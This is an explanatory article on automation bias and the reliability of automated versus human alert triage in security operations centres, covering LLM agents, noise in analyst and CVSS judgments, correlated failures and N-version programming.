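# Automation bias and the reliability of automated security decisions

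## What is an automated security decision, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or their own checking. Early research on it dealt largely with aviation, where pilots work with autopilots and warning systems. Computer security now has a similar arrangement. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. Much of its work is deciding how to handle alerts, the warnings that detection tools raise when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to flag harmless activity. Software increasingly helps make these decisions, and it can make some of them without human review.

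Organisations usually automate security decisions because they receive too many alerts for people to review. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. An automated decision is therefore often made on an alert that nobody would have looked at, so comparing it only with the work of a careful analyst who has half an hour to spare would overstate how well people handle alerts in practice.

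### One alert, from login to response

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) describes the core tasks of every SOC: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. Suppose an accountant in Leeds, who has never signed in from outside Britain, signs in from Brazil at 3 a.m.

The login service records the time, account, network address and device. The record goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects an organisation's logs and lets analysts search them. A detection rule compares Brazil with the countries in the account's history and raises an alert. Software has already made a decision at this point, because somebody gave the rule a list of exceptions, and a login from a country on that list would not have raised an alert.

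Next, the alert may go to a filter. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that sit between the detection tools and the analysts' queue and either pass or suppress each alert. Analysts don't normally see the suppressed alerts.

If the alert passes, it reaches triage, where the first decision is whether to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation, usually by a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for an alert whose rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern although the activity is legitimate in that environment. The accountant's alert is a benign trigger if she is on holiday in Brazil, but the start of an intrusion if someone else there has her password. The alert can look the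 same in both cases, so whoever does the triage needs surrounding evidence to tell them apart, such as whether she is travelling, whether the laptop is hers, and what happened in her mailbox afterwards.

After escalation, a more senior analyst or software reconstructs what the account did and checks whether other accounts show the same pattern. The response might be to end the session, reset the password or disable the account. Software can do each of these within seconds.

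In triage, wrongly closing an alert is more harmful than wrongly escalating it. A wrong escalation takes some of an analyst's time before the analyst finds the mistake. A closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so a wrong closure lets the attack continue.

### Playbooks, classifiers and LLM agents

Quite different kinds of software can make the triage decision, and they go wrong differently.

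A playbook is a fixed list of steps with conditions. For the Leeds login, it might check the accountant's travel calendar and close the alert if the calendar shows a trip to Brazil. Otherwise, it might message her and escalate if she does not answer within ten minutes. Hubbard writes that such playbooks are mostly deterministic and that one unexpected input breaks the whole workflow. A broken workflow is easier to notice than a playbook that runs to the end on a bad assumption. For example, an attacker who can read the accountant's calendar could wait for her trip to Brazil before logging in, and the playbook would close the alert.

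A trained classifier has no such hand-written steps. Its designers turn each alert into a list of numbers (the hour, the distance from the last login, the age of the device) and fit a function to past alerts with recorded outcomes. Ndichu and colleagues describe the filtering version as a function from that list to one of two results, pass or suppress. The classifier can reproduce the habits of the people who labeled its training data. If analysts closed every alert from one cloud provider's addresses with little review, the classifier will probably learn to close them too.

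An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses searches and other tool calls, reads the results and reaches a decision. Tsegai and colleagues stress that agents differ from earlier automation in who picks the evidence. Earlier automation processes evidence by a predefined procedure and does not look for more when the evidence is insufficient. An agent can look for more, though it might also stop after one search. For example, it might search for other logins from the same Brazilian address, find three more accounts and investigate those, without anyone having specified these steps beforehand.

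*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares fixed rules with an LLM agent in a small demonstration on six synthetic alerts. The rules caught three of the four alerts that deserved escalation, and the agent caught all four. The agent also gave reasons for its decisions. For example, it closed an alert about a suspicious browser signature because the traffic came from a software-build system and carried no malicious indicators. The survey concludes that LLM-based triage can reduce missed detections, but six synthetic alerts are far too few to support that conclusion. Because only four deserved escalation, a single alert changes the detection rate by 25 percentage points. The demonstration is still a useful illustration of what each kind of system produces.

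### Who has the last word

The same kind of software can have more or less authority. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, modelled on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the first level, people do everything by hand. At the second, the software scores the Leeds login as high-risk and suggests a password reset, and an analyst decides what to do. At the third, the software prepares to lock the account, but an analyst must approve the lock first. At the fourth, the software locks the account itself, and analysts review its work periodically or step in when it flags something uncertain or new. At the fifth, the software acts alone, and people audit it and set policy.

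The scale fits disruptive actions better than it fits triage. In Mohsin and colleagues' example of approval, an analyst must confirm before the software isolates critical servers. None of their examples of software at work requires a person's approval before an alert closes. The scale fits even less well in their example of software that only makes recommendations, where machine learning scores alerts by severity and analysts review the high-severity ones. If nobody has time to review the rest, the software has in effect closed them, even though the SOC would honestly describe it as advisory.

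They also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, and T is the trust that the software has earned. Each is between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Autonomy sensibly falls with complexity and risk and rises with trust. But when T is 1, the subtracted term is zero, and the software acts alone however risky the task is. The safety of this depends on whether the trust is justified. T is based partly on past performance, and a SOC that does not know which attacks its software closed does not really know how well the software has performed.

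### How widely SOCs use AI in 2026

The best recent figures come from SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), the security-training organisation's tenth yearly survey, with 444 qualified responses from practitioners and a separate module for 69 senior executives. The survey found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, with 36% having built them into a defined workflow and 43% using them outside one. The latter figure was 40% in the 2025 survey, but a three-point difference is too small to call a trend with samples of this size.

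Crowley (2026), who wrote the survey report, sees the gap as a new kind of operational risk: "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge." His interpretation is plausible, but the published question was whether AI is a defined part of SOC operations, and someone who uses it informally may still check every answer. The 79% figure also doesn't distinguish a chat assistant that drafts a search from an agent that closes alerts at night, so it can't be used to infer how many alerts software closes on its own. It is also a share of individual respondents, although SANS's summary gives it as 79% "of SOCs".

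Crowley's figures on what triggers a response from a SOC team bear more directly on triage. Respondents named endpoint alerts (86%), automated SIEM alerts (78%), problems that users bring to the SOC (77%) and evidence from hunting (63%), in which analysts search for attackers without waiting for an alert. A SOC therefore has other chances to find an attack after wrongly closing an alert, but it relies heavily on alerts.

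### Four outcomes and two rates

Every alert is either attack-related or harmless and receives one of two decisions, so there are four possible outcomes. Ndichu and colleagues use separate symbols for the true state and the assigned label, which is useful because in daily work a SOC has only the assigned label. The counts below are for AIDA, a system of several LLM agents that Tsegai and colleagues designed and tested on 225 attack-related and 1,022 harmless alerts. The counts are calculated from AIDA's published rates.

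| | Closed | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | Miss, or false negative: 7 | Caught attack, or true positive: 218 |
| Harmless | Correct closure, or true negative: 1,010 | False alarm, or false positive: 12 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attack-related alerts that the system closed, which is 7 out of 225 (3.1%) in the top row. The negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that were harmless, which is 1,010 out of 1,017 (99.3%) in the left column.

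Miss rate and negative predictive value are easy to confuse, and the confusion nearly always favours the software. In the same test, the best of five more common agent designs missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 40.4%, yet its negative predictive value still works out at about 92%. A program that closed every alert unread would have a miss rate of 100% and a negative predictive value of 82%. Its negative predictive value would be even higher where attacks are rarer than in this test. At one large site that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, so the same program would be correct in about 99.99% of its closures. A vendor who advertises that nearly all closed alerts were harmless has therefore told the buyer almost nothing about missed attacks.

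The table does not include alerts that nobody decides on, which Ndichu and colleagues measure separately as an uninvestigated rate. For the attacker, leaving an alert undecided has the same effect as closing it.

### Four terms for human reliance

The rates above can describe either software or a person making decisions. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept software's output despite contrary evidence, and it is different from bias inside a model. Suppose the triage tool labels the Leeds login "employee travel, harmless". The analyst can see from the door records that the accountant entered the Leeds office an hour earlier, which contradicts the label. The analyst shows automation bias by closing the alert anyway because the tool is usually right.

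Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. Closing an alert counts as acting, so the analyst's closure is a commission error, as is disabling an innocent colleague's account because the tool recommended it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the intruder sets the accountant's mailbox to forward her invoices to an outside address, and no rule covers this. The analyst has the mailbox log open for another reason and scrolls past the entry.

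Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a SOC might ask an analyst to re-examine twenty automatically closed alerts each day. After three months without finding a mistake, the analyst spends only five seconds on each alert before marking it as checked. This can count as complacency even if no error has happened yet, but not if the tool is reliable enough to justify such light checking. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the tool's miss rate, which can't be determined from five-second checks.

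Researchers differ on how to distinguish automation bias from complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, so the two terms nearly match commission and omission. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* notes that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and offers a single attention-based model for both. According to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, which is a fair description of most shifts in a SOC.

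The software's degree of autonomy affects which error is more likely. An analyst who approves recommendations all day constantly risks commission errors. When the software closes alerts by itself, the analyst has no advice to accept, and the greater risks are omission errors and too little checking afterwards.

### Varied errors and repeated errors

Different people make different mistakes. If ten analysts review the Leeds login, some will close it and others will escalate it, and the same analyst may decide differently at the end of a night shift. This unwanted variation between judgments of the same case is called noise. In Hubbard's small example from the maintenance of detection rules, whether anyone reviewed a rule often depended on "the opinion of whoever was on the team that week."

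Software can remove much of this variation. A playbook treats the same login the same way at noon and at 3 a.m., so a flaw in its logic produces a systematic error, one that recurs whenever the same kind of case appears. For example, a playbook might close the alert for every foreign login in which the user approved a prompt on her phone. An attacker who pesters people into approving such prompts would get past it every time, whereas one or two of the ten analysts might have been suspicious enough to call the accountant. LLM agents are less consistent than playbooks, since an agent may run different searches on the same alert on different days, but they can still tend toward the same conclusion in the same situation, as Tsegai and colleagues found for searches that came back empty.

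The repeated error is easier to correct than ten people's habits, because once the team discovers the flaw in the playbook, a single edit fixes it for every future login.

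## How inconsistent are human security decisions?

Ten analysts who disagree about the Leeds login may do so for different reasons. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise in their book *Noise* (2021). Level noise is a difference in overall strictness. For example, one analyst escalates 15 of every 100 alerts and her colleague escalates 8. Pattern noise is a difference in how people weigh particular cases. Two analysts may escalate equally often, but one worries about foreign logins and the other about mailbox changes, so they escalate different alerts. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment over time. For example, an analyst may judge the same alert differently at the end of a night shift.

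A SOC can reduce level noise by agreeing on a threshold and pattern noise by agreeing on what evidence to check, but these agreements do little to reduce noise caused by fatigue. Researchers can measure the three separately only if the same people judge the same cases more than once. The closest security study to this design looks at how people score software vulnerabilities.

### Scoring the same vulnerability twice

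The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software weakness from 0 to 10. The person scoring chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the weakness over a network, and a formula turns them into a score. A score of 4.0 or more counts as Medium, 7.0 as High and 9.0 as Critical, and many companies use these categories to decide what to patch first. According to the official specification, scoring is meant to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization."

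*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) tested how consistently 196 people scored vulnerabilities. They had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four of eight vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The researchers concentrated on three metrics that experienced users had said cause arguments, so the results describe the difficult part of CVSS rather than its average performance.

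One of these metrics is Attack Vector, which records where an attack can come from. For a flaw in Google Chrome that a malicious PDF could trigger, about 70% of participants chose "network" and 30% chose "local". For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose "local" and 40% chose "network". The majority agreed with the official guidance both times. For a banking app that let attackers intercept its traffic, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent", which means the attacker must be on a nearby network.

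User Interaction records whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work. Participants judged two cases of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a website visitor's browser. When the victim had to click a crafted link, 76% answered that the attack required interaction, but only 58% did when the code was already stored on the website. However, the official examples count visiting the page as interaction.

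Agreement was worst on Scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. On all five vulnerabilities tested, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed". One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." This is almost literally true. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variance of the real answers with the variance that random answers would produce:

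Finn's coefficient = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

If the two answers count as 0 and 1, a 60–40 split has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and coin tosses have a variance of 0.25. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04, and full agreement would give 1. The published values for Scope range from 0.035 to 0.080.

Disagreement on a metric doesn't always change a flaw's severity rating. The official answers for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ only in Attack Vector, and their scores, 8.8 and 7.8, are both High. Scope can matter more. A database flaw in a Cisco product scores 7.2, also High, when Scope is Unchanged, but changing only that answer raises the score to 9.1, which is Critical. People agree on Scope little better than chance, yet their answer could determine how soon a company patches this flaw.

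The participants' comments suggest both level noise and pattern noise, although Wunder and colleagues did not calculate how much each contributed. One participant had never scored anything as a change of scope, a personal threshold that applies to every case. Another belonged to "the UI:R camp" on stored cross-site scripting, which holds that this kind of attack requires user interaction. A third had already decided that a web server revealing its software version should score Low and deliberately chose a wrong Attack Vector to get that score, so the formula could not remove the noise in that judgment.

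Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how many answers were correct, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in correctness, which is why Wunder and colleagues mostly blame CVSS itself.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original vulnerabilities again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these people, 68% put at least one vulnerability in a different severity category from before.

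| Vulnerability | People | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 118 ratings | 67 | 24 | 27 |

The 68% is the share of participants who changed at least one of their two repeated ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, which is a better guide to how often a second score differs from the first. Ratings went up about as often as down, so the participants had not simply become stricter. The changes also don't seem to come from a few careless people. If each repeated rating had changed independently at the rates in the table, about 68% of participants would have changed at least one, which matches the observed share.

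Some of these changes may reflect what participants learned over the nine months rather than occasion noise. People would probably also be more consistent on clearer cases. Wunder and colleagues chose the scripting and Acrobat cases because participants had disagreed about them more than about similar cases, and several participants didn't consider the other two to be vulnerabilities.

*The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2021) offers a rough comparison of occasion noise with disagreement between people. Mell, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and two other researchers each ranked the 65 most common combinations of CVSS answers by severity three times. Two rankings by the same person conflicted on an average of 440 of the 2,080 possible pairs (21%), and two rankings by different people conflicted on an average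 of 622 (30%). Mell's percentages are half as large, apparently because he divided by twice the number of pairs. Either way, people disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as with each other. The true ratio could be quite different, because the study included only three people, none of them an experienced vulnerability analyst.

Scoring a vulnerability is a different task from triaging an alert. The scorer reads a written description and judges how bad an attack would be, and the right answer depends partly on convention. The analyst has to decide where to look and find out whether an attack is happening, which is a matter of fact. Triage might be more consistent than scoring because good evidence settles many cases, or less consistent because two analysts can look at different evidence for the same alert. The 43% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how inconsistent triage is.

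### How junior analysts investigate alerts

First-tier analysts, usually the most junior people in a SOC, do most of the triage. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) tested ten such analysts, all interns from a university security programme, at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. The researchers took 178 alerts from a customer's network and generated 22 more by replaying recorded attacks. Each analyst reviewed 80 of these alerts and decided whether to escalate each one.

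Five analysts worked in their usual way. The other five followed a four-stage process: checking whether the alert is relevant to the customer, looking for related alerts, examining the logs and the affected machine, and looking for evidence of the attack itself. The process had no rule for when to escalate. A more senior analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 alerts, including all 22 from the replayed attacks.

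The analysts who followed the process were right 92% of the time, and the others 82%. The whole difference came from attack-related alerts. Analysts who followed the process caught 39 of 44, missing 11%, while the others caught 29 of 44, missing 34%. On harmless alerts, each group made 3 mistakes in 56 decisions.

Individual results varied much more without the process. In the unstructured group, one analyst caught 3 of 8 attack-related alerts and another caught 8 of 9. In the structured group, results ranged from 9 of 11 to 8 of 8. The structure may well have reduced noise, but the numbers are tiny, and Kersten and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between individual analysts. They also found no clear evidence of level noise. The unstructured analysts escalated between 7 and 12 of their 80 alerts, and chance could easily produce that spread. With five people in each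 group, the study could have detected only a very large difference in strictness.

The researchers also did not assign the interns to groups at random. The first five received the process and extra training in it, and the next five served as the comparison. Part of the improvement could come from stronger interns in the first group or from the extra training.

The analysts' written reasons are more informative about pattern noise than the statistics, because they show the private rules that can lead analysts to make different mistakes. One analyst closed an alert about an infected machine contacting its controller, reasoning that the connection contained only 10 packets and that anything below 50 could be dismissed. The SOC had no such rule for this kind of alert. The researchers later learned that 50 was a relevant threshold for password-guessing attacks, and the analyst had apparently applied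 it to every kind of alert.

Analysts can also share the same bias. Several expected any alert based on JA3, a fingerprint of how a program sets up an encrypted connection, to be a false alarm because such alerts nearly always had been. Two of them closed a JA3 alert that belonged to a real attack. An analyst using the process also remarked that such alerts were never interesting, but escalated this one after gathering more evidence. A second opinion from a colleague with the same expectation would have helped little.

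In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues studied how analysts make such decisions. Five interns talked aloud through 400 investigations while the researchers recorded their voices and screens. The study used the same mix of 200 alerts as the 2023 experiment, so the two may overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In 97% of investigations, analysts gathered logs or other information about the affected machine. They considered the alert's relevance in only 53%, related alerts in 48% and direct evidence about the attack in 58%. The order of steps also depended on the analyst. One always began an attack-related alert by reading the detection rule. Another once started with the wrong log and went back and forth eight times between the logs and checking whether an address was malicious. Analysts often relied on memory, especially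 of earlier alerts, and analysts who have worked different shifts remember different things.

Kersten and colleagues then built a panel into the SIEM that listed the four types of information and ran some of the searches automatically. In 36 investigations with the panel, four other interns considered relevance every time and looked at related alerts in 89% of cases. They also took fewer actions on attack-related alerts. The panel made checking more uniform, but the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the decisions, so it is unclear whether the panel reduced misses.

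### Rare attacks are easier to miss

Some human errors push everyone in the same direction, so they are not noise. In the prevalence effect, for example, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Someone who has just closed 500 harmless alerts expects the next one to be harmless and needs stronger evidence to conclude otherwise.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect with a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so halving the attack rate from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as halving it from 20% to 10%. According to the security company Kaspersky, the participants were 33 students. If they were divided equally, the 1% group saw only about 33 attacks in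 total, which is enough to show a large effect but not to establish the shape of the curve.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automation stops more attacks, the person using it becomes more likely to miss the ones that remain. Whether this applies to a SOC depends on what the automation removes. A filter that suppresses mostly harmless alerts leaves analysts with a higher proportion of attacks, which should make them better at noticing them. A tool that blocks the obvious attacks and leaves the harmless alerts in the queue has the opposite effect.

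The prevalence effect also makes Kersten and colleagues' accuracy figures look optimistic. In their 2023 experiment, 11% of the alerts were attack-related and every batch of 20 contained an attack. At the large site mentioned earlier, attack-related alerts are roughly a thousand times rarer. The 34% miss rate for unstructured analysis could therefore be considerably higher in daily work, but the email task can't be used to calculate how much higher because it didn't test prevalence below 1%.

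### Does the quality of investigations fall during a shift?

Analysts often say that their work gets worse as a shift goes on, which would be a form of occasion noise with a predictable direction. *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, presents a benchmark that seems to confirm this. The 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about publicly accessible cloud storage and one about failed logins. Some worked manually and others used Dropzone AI, a commercial product that investigates alerts, so the benchmark tested the product as well as human stamina.

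Assessors checked each written answer against seven things that an ideal investigation would cover. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the group with AI. The manual group's descriptions of its steps became 27% shorter, while the AI group's became 7% longer.

The Cloud Security Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but participants handled only two alerts, which seems too few to tire them. The alerts were different, so the second may have been harder to cover fully. Giving half the participants the alerts in the opposite order would separate the two explanations. The assessors also gave credit only for what participants wrote down, so someone who made a check but didn't mention it would have scored the same as someone who skipped it.

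On the storage alert, 97% of the AI group and 68% of the manual group correctly judged whether further action was necessary. On the login alert, 85% and 63% did. The AI group was more accurate both times, but its accuracy was 12 points lower on the login alert, compared with 5 points lower for the manual group. Fatigue alone does not easily explain why the AI group's accuracy dropped more than the manual group's while its completeness dropped less.

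### Target in 2013 and 3CX in 2023

In two well-known attacks, people received a true alert and discounted it. In late 2013, intruders installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to collect stolen payment-card data. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that Target's detection software had detected the malware and that a monitoring team in Bangalore had passed the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis. Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. The intruders took about 40 million card numbers. According to Bloomberg, the software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off.

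The Target case shows that escalation offers no protection if the next person also discounts the alert. The same mistake was more widespread in the 3CX case. In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into official updates of the desktop calling program made by 3CX, a business-telephone company. Security products began to flag the program around 22 March, and customers asked on 3CX's forum whether these were false alarms. Some set their security software to allow it. A week later, the security company CrowdStrike publicly identified the activity as an attack.

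It was reasonable to guess that the alert was a false alarm, since the program came from its real maker and carried a valid digital signature. But people in many organisations could make the same guess for the same reason, so human errors can be correlated, much like the errors of a playbook that many companies have copied.

Neither case shows how often analysts discount true alerts. Both became famous because the attack succeeded, and nobody counted the similar alerts that analysts closed correctly in the same months.

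### The missing experiment

In none of this research did many analysts repeatedly judge the same live alerts. Suppose that twenty analysts each judged the same 200 alerts, then judged them again a few weeks later. Differences in their overall escalation rates would measure level noise. Stable disagreements about particular alerts would measure pattern noise, and reversals by the same analyst would measure occasion noise. Researchers could measure all three without knowing which alerts were real attacks. In Kersten and colleagues' 2023 experiment, by comparison, four analysts judged each alert only once, two with the process and two without.

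The experiment would be expensive because a SOC would have to pay analysts to repeat thousands of decisions. The SOC would also need a frozen copy of the evidence, since logs expire and a colleague may have reset the accountant's password before the next analyst looks. Analysts would remember the striking alerts from the first round, so the second round would probably understate their inconsistency on those alerts.

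## When is one systematic error safer than many varied ones?

Replacing ten inconsistent analysts with one consistent program can make decisions more accurate on average, even if the program leans further in the wrong direction than the analysts do. The reason is a formula at the centre of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, which Kahneman summarises as "bias-squared plus noise-squared":

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

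An error here is the difference between a judgment and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Each error is b + n, where b is the bias and n is the remainder, which averages zero. The squared error is b² + 2bn + n². Over many judgments, the middle term averages zero, so the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared.

Suppose the right risk score for the Leeds login is 70 out of 100. The analysts' scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 12, so their mean squared error is 5² + 12² = 169. A program gives the login 60 every time, so its mean squared error is 10² + 0² = 100. The program has twice the analysts' bias but is more accurate by this measure.

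Systematic and varied errors are not equivalent for a SOC, although Kahneman calls them equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. In the formula, a score that is 10 points too high counts the same as one that is 10 points too low, but the low score may close the alert for a real attack. An average can also hide opposite biases. A program that scores foreign logins 10 points too low and mailbox changes 10 points too high can have an average bias of zero while getting both kinds of alert wrong every time.

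Miss rate and mean squared error don't measure whether errors fall on the same cases, and this is their most important omission. Imagine 50 attacks that raise two alerts each, and two security operations centers (SOCs) that each miss 12 of the 100 alerts. The two SOCs have the same miss rate and the same mean squared error. The first SOC's misses fall at random, so it misses both alerts for about 0.12 × 0.12 × 50 = 0.7 attacks on average. The second SOC's misses come in pairs, so it misses both alerts for 6 attacks.

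### Several chances to catch one attack

Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate the effect of shared errors, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the model splits a component's failures into those that happen independently and those whose cause also disables every backup. For example, one of two pressure sensors can wear out alone, but a blockage in the pipe that feeds them will disable both. The model's parameter, β (beta), is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.

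For triage, let m be the miss rate and k the number of alerts that an attack raises. The chance of missing all k alerts is then approximately:

βm + ((1 − β)m)^k

The first term covers shared misses. For example, a playbook might have an exception that closes every alert about the accountant's account. The second term covers the remaining misses, which have to happen k times in a row for the attack to go unnoticed.

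The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers. The miss rates are close to those of the interns who followed a process in Kersten and colleagues' experiment (11%) and of the AIDA system (3.1%), but those two results come from different alerts. The values of β are assumptions.

| Who decides | m | β | One alert | Two alerts | Three alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
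| Analysts with more shared errors | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Machine with fewer shared errors | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Machine | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Machine with more shared errors | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

When an attack raises one alert, the machine (β = 0.5) is a quarter as likely to miss it as the analysts (β = 0.1). With two alerts, the gap narrows, and the machine misses 15 attacks in 1,000 while the analysts miss 24. With three, the machine still misses 15, but the analysts miss only 13.

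The order reverses because extra alerts reduce only the second term. For the analysts, that term falls from 0.108 with one alert to 0.012 with two and 0.001 with three. The first term stays at 0.012 for the analysts and 0.015 for the machine. Rausand and Lundteigen likewise observe that, in physical equipment, the shared part of the failure probability is the same however engineers arrange the backups.

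With enough alerts, the comparison depends only on βm. The machine's miss rate is a quarter of the analysts', so the machine is safer as long as its β is less than four times theirs. If the analysts' β is 0.1, the machine's must be below 0.4. If the analysts' β is 0.3, their shared misses alone are 0.036, which exceeds the machine's total miss rate, so the machine would be safer for any number of alerts, even if all its misses were shared.

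The argument that varied human errors protect an organisation therefore holds only if analysts share very few errors. The studies described above did not measure how many they share, but they give reasons to doubt that the number is so low. Two of Kersten and colleagues' interns closed the same kind of alert about a real attack because both had learned to expect false alarms. One tired analyst may also handle all three alerts from the same attack, so the organisation would not have three separate chances to catch it.

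The machine's β of 0.5 may also be too high. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values between 0.005 and 0.1, and an older one from 1987 goes up to about 0.3. Identical copies of a program presumably have more in common than two sensors do, so a higher value is reasonable when an attack triggers several similar alerts. But if the attack triggers one alert about a login and another about a mailbox rule, a flaw in how the playbook assesses logins may not affect the second alert.

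The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause hides every alert. A real flaw might hide only two of three, and then the formula overstates the danger. The model is best for showing when one kind of error is safer than the other, and much less useful for predicting how many attacks a particular SOC will miss.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

A SOC can also get a second chance to catch an attack by giving the same alert to two different programs. If each program misses 3% of attack-related alerts and their errors are independent, only 0.09% of those alerts (0.03 × 0.03) will be missed by both. Engineers once hoped for similar gains from N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the versions vote on each answer.

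*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

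Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. From each program's failure rate, Knight and Leveson could calculate how often two or more should fail on the same test by coincidence. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the failure rates, the chance that no program fails is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that at least two programs fail is 1 minus P₀ (the chance that none fail) minus the chance that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software-engineering blog post, gives 127 in the million as the expected number of tests on which at least two programs fail. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

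All the shared mistakes that the researchers found in a preliminary analysis involved both universities, so they didn't come from one university's teaching. One concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of those same tests.

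However, a shared misconception doesn't always cause many shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one of them failed on only eight tests.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Their students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts gave them the most trouble. Some alerts are probably also harder for everyone, such as the 3CX warnings that people in many organisations took for false alarms.

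The experiment shows that the benefit of a second program can be much smaller than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. Knight and Leveson explicitly say that it doesn't show a second program is useless. A recent repetition of the experiment lets us see which errors voting removes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original task to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language often made no difference. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

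Voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is a useful engineering strategy.

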